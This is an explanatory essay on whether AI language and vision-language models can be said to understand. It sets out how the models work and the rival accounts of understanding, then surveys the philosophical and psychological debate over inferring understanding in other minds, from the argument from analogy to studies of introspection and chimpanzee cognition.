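# Does "Understanding" Apply to AI Models? How We Ascribe Comprehension and What Behaviour Can Show

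## What it means to ask whether a model understands

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) models understand the language and images they process. The dispute is mostly about large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and vision-language models, which take in images as well as text and answer in text. These models answer questions, summarise documents and describe photographs, often well enough that users describe them as understanding. Some researchers think this description is accurate, at least for some models and subjects. Others think the models reproduce patterns from text that people wrote without understanding any of it. The two sides disagree partly about the models and partly about what must be true of anything, including a person, for the word "understand" to apply.

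### How the models work

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before the calculation starts, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or word fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

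The model converts each of these numbers into a vector, a long list of numbers that can carry information about what the token might mean. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention can remove the animal features. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks a token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

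A model's weights start out random, as the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). During training, the model processes passages of real text, mostly from the internet, and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 1 in 2 and about 4.6 for 1 in 100. Nobody labels the text or tells the model what any word refers to.

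Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and on human ratings of its outputs. They also train many recent models to work through a problem in writing before answering. So "it just predicts the next word" fairly describes how a chatbot produces text and the first stage of its training, but it leaves out much of what shaped current systems.

A vision-language model adds two parts in front of the language model: a vision encoder and a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take in. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, the encoder usually cuts the picture into square patches, turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and uses attention to mix information between patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 turns an image of 896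 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, 4,096 in all, then averages neighbouring patches to produce a 16 × 16 grid. The language model therefore receives 256 "visual tokens", each of which stands for a square 56 pixels wide. These sit in the prompt beside the text tokens, and the model then processes both in the same way. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the penalty used to train such a system on next-token prediction contains no incentive to preserve what was in the image. If the model can guess the right words without the picture, training does not penalise it for ignoring the picture.

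### System, target and account

Both sides of the dispute accept this description of the machinery, so the machinery alone does not settle the dispute. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist, proposes phrasing every such question as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target of understanding.

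To ask whether S understands T, we need to specify both S and T. S could be a whole class of networks, one trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person who prompts it. T could be English syntax, the meanings of words, Newtonian mechanics or a particular patient. The question "Do language models understand language?" specifies neither. Two people can therefore answer it differently without contradicting each other, if one is thinking of a certain chatbot and English grammar and the other of every possible text-trained network and the meanings of words.

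Chen and colleagues distinguish two core accounts of what "understand" means. On an ability-based account, understanding something means being able to do the right things with it, such as answering questions about it, predicting it, solving problems that involve it, and working out what would have happened if something had been different. On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal representations or processes, for instance a "world model", a representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world.

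On an ability-based account, we have to infer a general ability from a finite number of observed successes, which is difficult because AI models often do well on a familiar test and worse on a slightly different one. A model-based account has to specify which internal properties matter and how anyone could detect them. It also has to deal with representations that are present but unused. Suppose a brain scan showed that someone's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but this person misapplies the law whenever it comes up. Most of us would hesitate to say that the person understands it.

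Some philosophers add a causal-history requirement, on which understanding takes more than abilities or representations: these must also have come about through the right connection to the thing understood. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with an image classifier that sorts a picture into "class 949". To find out that this class means strawberries, one looks at what the training pictures showed and what the human labellers meant. In another of their examples, an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. It has never dealt with a second woman, Alex B., who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history, since its abilities and internal state don't distinguish between them.

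On some accounts, understanding also requires conscious experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner, whom the review quotes, imagines a mother telling her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The daughter can use the word perfectly well but lacks the experience. Chen and colleagues suspect that experience matters mainly as a cause of understanding. Perhaps only someone who has been in love can form an adequate representation of love, in which case the understanding is the representation that the experience makes possible. They do not choose among the accounts and allow that several senses of "understanding" may be legitimate at once.

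### Two systems that predict a fall

The accounts come apart in a simple case from the same review. Two imaginary systems each receive a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of measurements: this far in 1 second, this far in 2 seconds, and so on. EQUATION computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On a certain test LOOK-UP returns the right distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. The formula does worse because it ignores air resistance, whose effects the measurements in the table include.

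Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on all these facts but disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is at least part of what understanding is, and picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks test performance is an indirect sign of what is inside the system, and picks EQUATION because its formula captures something about how the data arise that the table contains only implicitly.

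If the input is 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25, or about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing. LOOK-UP still counts as understanding under an ability-based account that considers only the original test, but only EQUATION does under one that requires success on new cases. AI researchers mostly mean the second version, since they regularly design tests that go beyond a system's training examples.

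The verdict is less clear if someone adds a rule to LOOK-UP that fills gaps by drawing a straight line between neighbouring entries. Ignoring air resistance, the entries for 2 and 3 seconds would be 19.6 and 44.1 metres, so the table would give about 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, which is about 4% too far. Anyone who holds an ability-based account then has to specify how much accuracy is enough, and over what range of times. They will probably have to treat understanding as a matter of degree, which Chen and colleagues accept on every account they discuss.

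On a model-based account, we can credit EQUATION with understanding without testing it on the new input, because it contains the rule that distance depends on the square of the time, while LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers. This would be true even if the two systems gave identical answers to every question anyone ever asked them.

If understanding requires a particular causal history, the result depends on facts the example leaves out. If the entries in LOOK-UP come from real measurements, the table has a direct causal connection to real falling objects and might count as understanding those particular falls, though hardly as understanding gravity. The origin of EQUATION is unspecified, but its success is good evidence that real measurements shaped it at some point. If they did, it may count as understanding gravity. A strict experience requirement would presumably deny understanding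 to both systems.

### What constitutes understanding and what is evidence of it

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could run more tests without getting closer to agreement, because they disagree about what a test result is. Dr Benchmark thinks performance is all or part of understanding, while Dr Decode thinks it is evidence of something separate, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Chen and colleagues think AI researchers often do not make clear which they mean when they report a score, and that this is why debates about machine understanding keep returning to the same arguments.

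The distinction still matters to someone who accepts an ability-based account. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines a domain by a set of questions, and understanding the domain as answering them satisfactorily. Among other things, this requires an average score across all the questions above a fairly high threshold, such as 0.7. For any interesting domain, the set is enormous or infinite, so nobody can ask every question. A tester can ask only a sample, and the score on that sample is evidence about the overall average that the definition requires.

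We can use statistics to measure how strong the evidence is. By Hoeffding's inequality, a system whose true average is below 0.7 has less than a 1% chance of averaging 0.75 or more on 1,000 questions drawn at random from the domain. This guarantee depends on the random draw, but most published tests are fixed, hand-compiled collections, and parts of them may have appeared in the training text.

Scores on exams designed for people are harder to interpret when a language model takes the exam. A law graduate who passes the bar exam has usually also acquired knowledge, habits and experience that the exam does not measure directly, and examiners rely on that. A model may get the same score without acquiring these. The graduate's score is evidence of legal understanding because of how people learn law, so anyone who wants to use the model's score as evidence has to show that something comparable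 is true of the model.

### Two senses of "deflationary"

Writers on this subject use "deflationary" for two different theses. One is that saying someone understands means only that they have certain abilities, or that it is useful to describe them as understanding, with no further inner fact involved. The definition in *Understanding Understanding* is close to this, because it leaves nothing more to find out once a system answers the questions well enough.

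The other thesis is about machines. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use "deflationism" for the view that ascriptions of mental states and capacities to language models are all mistaken, and "inflationism" for the view that at least some are accurate or appropriate. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly uses "deflationary view" for the claim that the models have no understanding and rely on superficial statistics. From here on, "deflationism about AI minds" refers to this thesis.

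The two theses are independent and often in tension. If understanding consists only of abilities, a machine with those abilities understands. Many people who deny that models understand do so because they think understanding also requires something else, such as contact with the world or conscious experience. Someone can hold both theses, but they then have to show that models lack the abilities that make up understanding.

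### Who stands where

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, described the state of opinion around the time ChatGPT appeared. They wrote that AI researchers had until recently generally agreed that their systems did not understand data the way people do, but that large language models had ended this agreement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, wrote that such systems understand a wide range of concepts "in a very real sense". But Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns from text alone learns the form of language and not its meaning, and Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun predicted that such systems would never get beyond a shallow understanding. Others thought the models were more like libraries or encyclopedias than anything that could understand.

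Mitchell and Krakauer reduced the debate to three questions, which match the accounts fairly well. The first is whether it is a category error to speak of understanding in a system that links words only to other words and never to experience. The answer depends on causal history and experience. The second, the model-based question, is whether the systems form something like the concepts and mental models that people have. The third is whether, if they do not, enormous numbers of statistical correlations could still produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, or a new and nonhuman form of it.

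To show how divided the field was, they cited a poll in which 51% of 480 researchers agreed, and 49% disagreed, that a model trained only on text could understand language. They gave the right percentages but the wrong sample size. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 480 people completed the survey, but its results cover only the 327 who had recently published at least two papers in natural language processing. Those 327 were about 5% of the researchers who met that condition, and the 51% excludes respondents who did not take a side.

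The statement was also weaker than summaries of the poll suggest. It said that some text-only model, given enough data and computing power, *could* understand language "in some non-trivial sense", so respondents could agree with it and still think that no model of 2022 did. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, so agreement might well have been somewhat below half in a more representative sample.

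Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. The near-even split therefore mixes disagreement about machines with disagreement about the word, in unknown proportions. Two other answers give some indication of what respondents meant. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other non-text data, so a sizeable group apparently thought that learning from something besides text mattered. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure how well a model understands language, while 51% thought a model could get understanding from text alone. At least roughly 15% of respondents therefore thought that a model could get understanding from text but that text-only tests could not measure it, so they could not have equated understanding with good performance on such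 tests.

Models have improved greatly since then. In July 2026 the mathematician Steven Strogatz interviewed Melanie Mitchell for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, shortly after an AI model had solved the unit distance problem, an old question from Paul Erdős, by joining two parts of mathematics in a new way. Mitchell was willing to call that creative. But when Strogatz asked what would count as evidence that a system understands, she replied that the word has many meanings and doubted that there is "any sort of single notion of real understanding". She thinks models understand along some dimensions and fail along others, and that deep understanding might be understanding along many of them.

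The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether models understand what they read and write. This division can persist even as models improve, because better performance can persuade someone who thinks understanding consists of abilities, but gives no reason to change sides to someone who thinks it requires experience.

People who look for understanding inside the system disagree about what is there. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette in 2025 that there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand. His own criterion is a coherent world model, and he judged that the world models of language models at the time fell short. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* takes a similar approach but concludes that models can develop internal organisation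 that warrants ascribing understanding to them in a literal sense. The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen (not the Chen of *Machine understanding*) says instead, in the same Gazette article, that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not.

Several recent authors reject both a simple yes and a simple no. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains, based on their generalisation and multistep reasoning, but denies that they have the experiential kind that people have. Keller and Eisenmann stress how different the models are from human beings but consider it premature to rule out that they understand. Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. They argue that our everyday practice of ascribing mental states gives us some reason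 to ascribe knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, though further evidence could overturn it, because we can make sense of these states without assuming much about the nature of the mind. Ascribing consciousness requires much stronger assumptions and so calls for greater caution. Understanding belongs with belief in this division if it consists in abilities or representations, and with consciousness if it requires experience.

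## How people infer understanding in others from their own experience

Grzankowski and colleagues start from our everyday practice of ascribing mental states. That practice developed among people before chatbots existed, and we rarely have to defend it. We usually need only a few minutes of conversation to say that a colleague understands a contract, or that a child doesn't yet understand fractions. Philosophers have asked what entitles us to make these judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* traces one form of the problem to an apparent asymmetry. Most of the time I know what I think and feel without consulting any evidence, but I seem to learn what you think and feel only from what you say and do.

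In the traditional account, known as the argument from analogy, other people behave as I do when I have certain mental states, so I infer that they have those states too.

### The argument in steps

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this inference in 1865. He asked what evidence he had that the "walking and speaking figures" around him had sensations and thoughts. He answered that they had bodies like his, which he knew in his own case to be a precondition of feelings, and that they showed the outward signs that feelings caused in him. Bertrand Russell's version, in *Human Knowledge* (1948), relies more on causes. I know from observing myself that a certain thought or feeling causes a certain act, and as far as I can tell nothing else does. If I then hear "I'm thirsty" when I am not thirsty, I infer that someone else is.

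Neither Mill nor Russell was writing about understanding in particular. Applied to understanding, the argument runs like this:

1. I can tell by introspection when I understand something, such as long division.
2. In my case, understanding long division produces certain behaviour. I divide new numbers correctly, explain the steps and notice mistakes.
3. Other people, who have bodies like mine, behave in the same way.
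4. Similar behaviour in similar bodies probably has a similar cause.
5. So other people who behave in this way probably understand long division too.

Nobody disputes step 3. Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because similar effects can have different causes. A pupil who copied the answers can hand in the same page of long division as one who worked them out. The philosopher Alec Hyslop therefore argues from similar causes to similar effects. If physical states of my body cause my mental states, similar physical states in your body should cause similar mental states in you. This principle is safer, but it makes the argument depend mostly on similar bodies rather than similar behaviour. In *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, Babic and Wilson (2026) argue that if Mill had had reason to think a hidden puppeteer produced the behaviour he saw, that behaviour would not have supported his conclusion.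 For similar reasons, they doubt that his argument can show that AI systems are conscious.

### One case, and no way to check the result

The most common objection is that the argument generalises from one mind, my own, to billions of others. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, quotes the philosopher John Dupré, who compares this to coming across a radio and concluding that all hard rectangular objects emit complicated noises. Dupré's complaint is partly about sample size and partly about whether the sample is typical. I can't assume that I am typical, because that is what the sceptic is asking.

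A. J. Ayer and others replied that each of us has observed our own mind many times and in many settings. Benham thinks this doesn't help, and he seems right, since all of those observations still come from one person. He argues instead that an analogy gets its strength from the relevant properties that two things share, rather than from the number of cases observed. Finding out the colour of swans requires looking at many swans, but a chemist can draw conclusions about gold in general from an experiment on one lump, because lumps of gold hardly vary.

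The comparison with gold is less helpful than it looks, though. Chemists can generalise from one lump because they have examined many others, but nobody has the access to other people's minds needed to build a similar record. Benham also doesn't say which similarities are relevant, which is a large part of the question about understanding. My neighbour and I have similar livers and speak the same language, and I need a reason to think the language matters more to understanding a contract. Brain research can supply such reasons, but only if researchers already treat other people's answers as signs of what they understand.

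Critics also object that nobody could ever check the conclusion. If I infer from smoke that there is a fire behind a hill, I can walk round the hill and look. Ayer noted that even our ignorance of the distant past is an accident of when we live, whereas "it is not an accident that one is not someone else". Telepathy wouldn't help, because a thought I had by telepathy would still be mine. Hyslop and Frank Jackson reply that nobody can refute the conclusion either, and that being unable to check it is not obviously relevant to whether the inference is reasonable.

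How serious this problem is depends on what we take understanding to be. If understanding long division is an ability, I can check my conclusion that someone else understands it by giving them more problems. If it is a process in the brain, instruments might one day detect it. The conclusion is impossible to check in principle only if it is about an experience that no one else can have.

### The beetle in the box

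The American philosopher Norman Malcolm, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, attacked Step 1 of the argument, which seems to assume that I learned what understanding is by looking inward and attaching a word to what I found. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein questions whether a word could get its meaning this way. He imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs. Only the diarist's own impression can show whether today's sensation is the same as last week's. Wittgenstein concludes that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so it makes no sense to talk about being right in this case.

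His best-known illustration is the beetle in the box. Suppose everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might then hold quite different things, the contents might keep changing, and some boxes might be empty. If people still had a use for the word "beetle", it would not name the thing in the box, because its use would stay the same whatever the box contained.

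Wittgenstein questioned whether "pain" works as a label for something each of us inspects in private, though he did not deny that people have pains. The same reasoning applies to "understand". A child who says she understands fractions, but then adds 1/2 and 1/3 to get 2/5, learns from her teacher that she doesn't understand them yet, whatever she found when she looked inward.

This creates a dilemma for the argument from analogy. If "understanding" means the thing I find in myself, it isn't clear what I mean when I say that you understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* describes a solipsist for whom "pain" means "my pain", and who therefore cannot make sense of anyone else having it. If the word has its ordinary public meaning, I already know how to apply it to other people and may not need an analogy with myself. P. F. Strawson similarly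 held that people can ascribe experiences to themselves only if they are also prepared to ascribe them to others.

Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor proposed a solution in 1965. They agreed that children don't learn words for mental states by introspection, but thought children learn them as parts of an explanatory scheme that connects mental states with one another and with behaviour, much as physicists introduce a particle that nobody can see. On this view, "understanding" can name something inside a person without getting its meaning from introspection. The beetle story also assumes that the contents of the box have no effects. If the beetle made a noise or moved the box, people could discuss it without looking inside. The story is therefore a problem for the view that understanding is an inner state that makes no difference to behaviour, or that we could learn the word only by introspection.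 It is much less of a problem for the view that understanding is whatever inside us makes competent behaviour possible.

### Explaining, seeing or presupposing other minds

Many philosophers would now drop the analogy and reason about minds as physicists reason about electrons, which we believe in because they explain what we observe better than the alternatives do. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we can justify belief in other minds in the same way. He considered three rival explanations: that God works other people like puppets, that only my behaviour is caused by mental states, and that other people's mental states are entirely different in nature from mine. He found all three implausible. David Chalmers thinks an argument of this kind is probably the best solution we will get. Unlike the analogy, it can support belief in the minds of animals and of people who behave very differently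 from me.

It is less clear whether this frees us from relying on our own case. Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that other people's observable behaviour is not enough to support belief in their minds unless we add what we know from our own. Pargetter's third rival shows why Melnyk might be right. Suppose a colleague explains a contract clearly. We can infer that something in her enables her to do this without relying on introspection. A stronger hypothesis is that she has the same kind of thing in her that I find in myself when I understand a contract. Her explanation fits this hypothesis no better than the weaker one. To prefer the stronger one, we have to add that people who are outwardly alike are probably inwardly alike, which returns us to the analogy with our own case.

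Other philosophers deny that we infer other minds. John McDowell thinks that we can literally see in someone's face that they are in pain. Fred Dretske held more cautiously that we can see *that* someone is angry without seeing the anger, just as we can see that someone is wealthy without seeing the wealth. His account requires the appearance of anger to be reliable, but does not refer to the observer's own anger. Sally sees that Tom is angry only if, in those conditions, he would not look angry to her unless he was.

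Perceptual accounts work best for emotions and pain, which have typical expressions, and their defenders don't extend them to every mental state. A listener's face may show that he has stopped following, but we can't see from a face that someone understands inheritance law, so we find out by asking questions.

We may instead presuppose other minds, without inferring or seeing them. In the eighteenth century Thomas Reid listed "there is life and intelligence in our fellow men" among the principles that guide perception and that we cannot prove. Dretske similarly thought that we can know what other people feel, but only presume that they have feelings. I would then not be projecting understanding from my own case. But presuming that someone has a mind does not tell us whether that person understands something specific, such as fractions.

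Psychologists who study how people make these judgements are divided along similar lines. According to "theory-theory", children build a theory of how minds work and use it to explain what people do. Some supporters think children then apply the same theory to themselves, so knowledge of one's own mind isn't the starting point. According to "simulation theory", we use our own minds as a model and work out what someone will think by imagining ourselves in their position. Many researchers now combine the two or add other methods, and which method we use may depend on how similar the other person is to us.

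### Do people know why they do what they do?

Anyone who reasons from their own case assumes that introspection reveals their understanding (step 1) and that this understanding produces their behaviour (step 2). Psychologists have tested assumptions of this sort. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when giving reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson also found a preference for the right among 378 people who compared four different nightgowns.

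In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Memorising this pair made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of intended answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

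Nisbett and Wilson's example that bears most directly on understanding is a 1931 study by the psychologist Norman Maier. Maier asked people to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me". A psychology professor reported an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some participants had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. All of them said the twirling had helped and the moving cord had not.

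Nisbett and Wilson concluded that we are conscious of the results of our thinking but have little or no direct access to the process. When someone asks us why we did something, we work out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would. In a study that supports this, they gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with certain descriptions left out for some of them. The descriptions had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the passage. Yet most students who had read the descriptions thought they had added to the passage's impact, and students who had not read them predicted almost the same thing.

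These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, objects that the study doesn't test introspection of a decision, because the position of the stockings caused the decision but wasn't part of the process of deciding. The objection is reasonable, but it gives only limited support to the argument from analogy, because step 2 is a claim about causes.

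*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence on the other side. The researchers ran five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each with nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from their choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together exactly. The researchers also described the task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

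Good guesswork could also produce accurate reports, so Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers did worse, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so the participants apparently knew something about their choices that the choices did not show. However, the participants knew from the start that they should attend to how they chose, and around half of those choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without the participants who used one attribute, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

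So introspection can reveal something about the causes of our behaviour, at least when the relevant factors are presented to us and we are watching for them. Neither was true for Maier's participants, and understanding a proof or a joke is probably more like their situation than like choosing a flat from a list of features.

### Feeling that one understands

Inferring understanding in others from one's own experience requires people to be right about their own understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question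 that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell after people tried to explain the items. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the effect is not just general overconfidence.

The fall in ratings has replicated, but its meaning is less certain. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate six devices, explain one and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained, but also for the other five. In two further experiments, people who tried to explain one thing reported knowing less about other things than a control group who only copied out a text. Someone who had struggled to explain a zipper, for example,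 became less sure of knowing how snow forms. Their knowledge of snow had not changed, so at least one of the two ratings must have reflected something besides their understanding of it, such as general confidence.

The wording of the question may also explain part of the fall. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions or for the mechanism. Someone who rates their understanding of a zipper highly may mean that they know how to use one, and may only realise what the researchers meant when they have to describe the parts. This person has misread the question rather than misjudged their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil's training with the scale should have reduced this problem, but it can't have removed it entirely.

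A further claim about the illusion has weaker support. Researchers reported in 2013 that people became more moderate in their politics after trying to explain how policies work, but *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three failures to replicate this, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. These failures cast doubt on the political effect of explaining, but not on the illusion itself.

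The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that we should distrust the feeling of understanding in science too. People treat this feeling as a sign that an explanation is correct, but Trout thought it comes partly from overconfidence and from hindsight bias, which makes a result seem to have been obvious all along. Many false theories in the history of science had supporters who felt they understood them. In his view, the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and it is worth relying on only when the explanation is accurate. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses Keil's experiments to argue similarly that people often have understanding without the sense of it, or the sense without the understanding, and that scientists may be as exposed to the illusion as anyone else.

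The feeling of understanding or not understanding is still useful, since someone who feels completely lost in a lecture on quantum theory is usually right. But people in these experiments discover that they don't understand a zipper by trying to explain one, and anyone listening to the explanation would find out the same way. At least for mechanisms, I often need to look at my own behaviour to tell whether I understand, whereas the argument from analogy assumes that I know my own understanding directly and infer only yours from behaviour.

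### "Now I can go on"

Wittgenstein had made a similar point decades earlier without experiments. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, one person writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and tries to find the rule. Suddenly the second person says, "Now I can go on!" Wittgenstein cautions against assuming that the understanding is whatever happened in the watcher at that moment, and that the exclamation reports it.

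Wittgenstein says that many different things could have happened. The man may have tried out formulas until he saw that n² + n − 1 fitted, since it gives 1 for n = 1, 5 for n = 2 and so on. He may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the next number must be 29 + 12, or 41. He may have recognised the series from school. Or he may have had no particular thought, only a sensation of "that's easy", and carried on writing. Any of these can accompany understanding, so understanding doesn't consist in any single one of them. Having the formula come to mind isn't enough either, because that could happen to someone who has no idea how to use it.

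The feeling can also be present when the understanding is missing. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a pupil taught to keep adding 2 continues correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists he is going on in the same way. He may well have felt as sure of the rule as his classmates did.

Wittgenstein suggests that we stop thinking of understanding as a mental process and look at the circumstances in which we say "Now I can go on". The man has, for example, learned algebra and used such formulas before. Given that background, he is justified in saying that he understands when the formula occurs to him, and "Now I can go on!" is more like a glad start of recognition than a report of something he has observed. There may still be a process in the brain that enables him to continue. But this is a problem for step 1, because when the man looks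 inward he finds an image, a formula or a feeling of ease, and any of these could occur without understanding.

### Chimpanzees and the causes of behaviour

The most systematic challenge to Step 2 has come from research on animals, which used the argument from analogy from early on. The nineteenth-century biologist George Romanes, quoted in *Carving Our Destiny* (2001), proposed to start from the operations of his own mind and the activities they prompted, and to infer by analogy what lay behind the activities of other organisms. In *Toward a Science of Other Minds*, Povinelli, Bering and Giambrone (2000) argue that this inference fails for an important class of mental states called second-order states. These are thoughts about mental states, such as the thought that a rival has seen the food or that I understand the question.

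Their evidence came from chimpanzees. In experiments that Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published in 1996, young chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people. They preferred to beg from a person facing them rather than one whose back was turned, but they were about as likely to beg from someone with a bucket over her head as from someone who could see them. Povinelli and his colleagues concluded that chimpanzees follow one another's gaze, deceive one another and make up after fights, but do not think of seeing as something that happens inside another animal, and probably don't represent mental states at all.

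From this they developed the "reinterpretation hypothesis", which holds that deception, grudges and reconciliation evolved long before any animal could think about minds. Humans later acquired that ability and began to describe the old behaviour in new terms. In passages that Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"* reproduces, they accept that our thoughts about mental states sometimes prompt what we do and may often help to regulate it, but say that in many cases these thoughts may only be convenient descriptions of behaviour that would have occurred anyway. They question the natural assumption that when we notice a mental state and then act, the noticing led to the act.

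The hypothesis does not dispute first-order states. Povinelli and his colleagues accept that chimpanzees, and most other species, may have mental states. My grasp of long division may well cause me to divide correctly, but the further thought "I understand this", which I find by introspection in step 1, may not help cause it. If that thought often comes afterwards as a description, then my having it is poor evidence that others who behave similarly have a similar thought.

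Many researchers reject Povinelli's evidence about apes. Danón reports that many prominent researchers now see good evidence that chimpanzees have at least a primitive understanding of others. In one of the main experiments, published in 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food, one of them hidden from the dominant animal by a barrier. The subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece. Competing for food may suit chimpanzees better than begging from people with buckets on their heads. Povinelli's animals had also grown up among their peers in a bare concrete enclosure, so may not have been typical of the species.

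Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, replied that no experiment of this type can settle the question. To work out that a rival sees the food, a chimpanzee must first notice something observable, such as the rival facing it with nothing in between. A chimpanzee that used a rule linking this observation directly to the rival's next action would make the same choice. They proposed a test that relies on the animal's own experience. A chimpanzee would first wear each of two differently coloured buckets, only one of which it could see through, and then choose which of two people wearing such buckets to beg from. In effect, this would test whether a chimpanzee can use the argument from analogy.

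Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, objects that this test is open to the same criticism. A chimpanzee might learn from its own stumbling that anyone wearing a red bucket moves clumsily, without ever thinking about seeing. She recommends giving chimpanzees a chance to look for explanations when someone behaves strangely, instead of asking them to predict behaviour.

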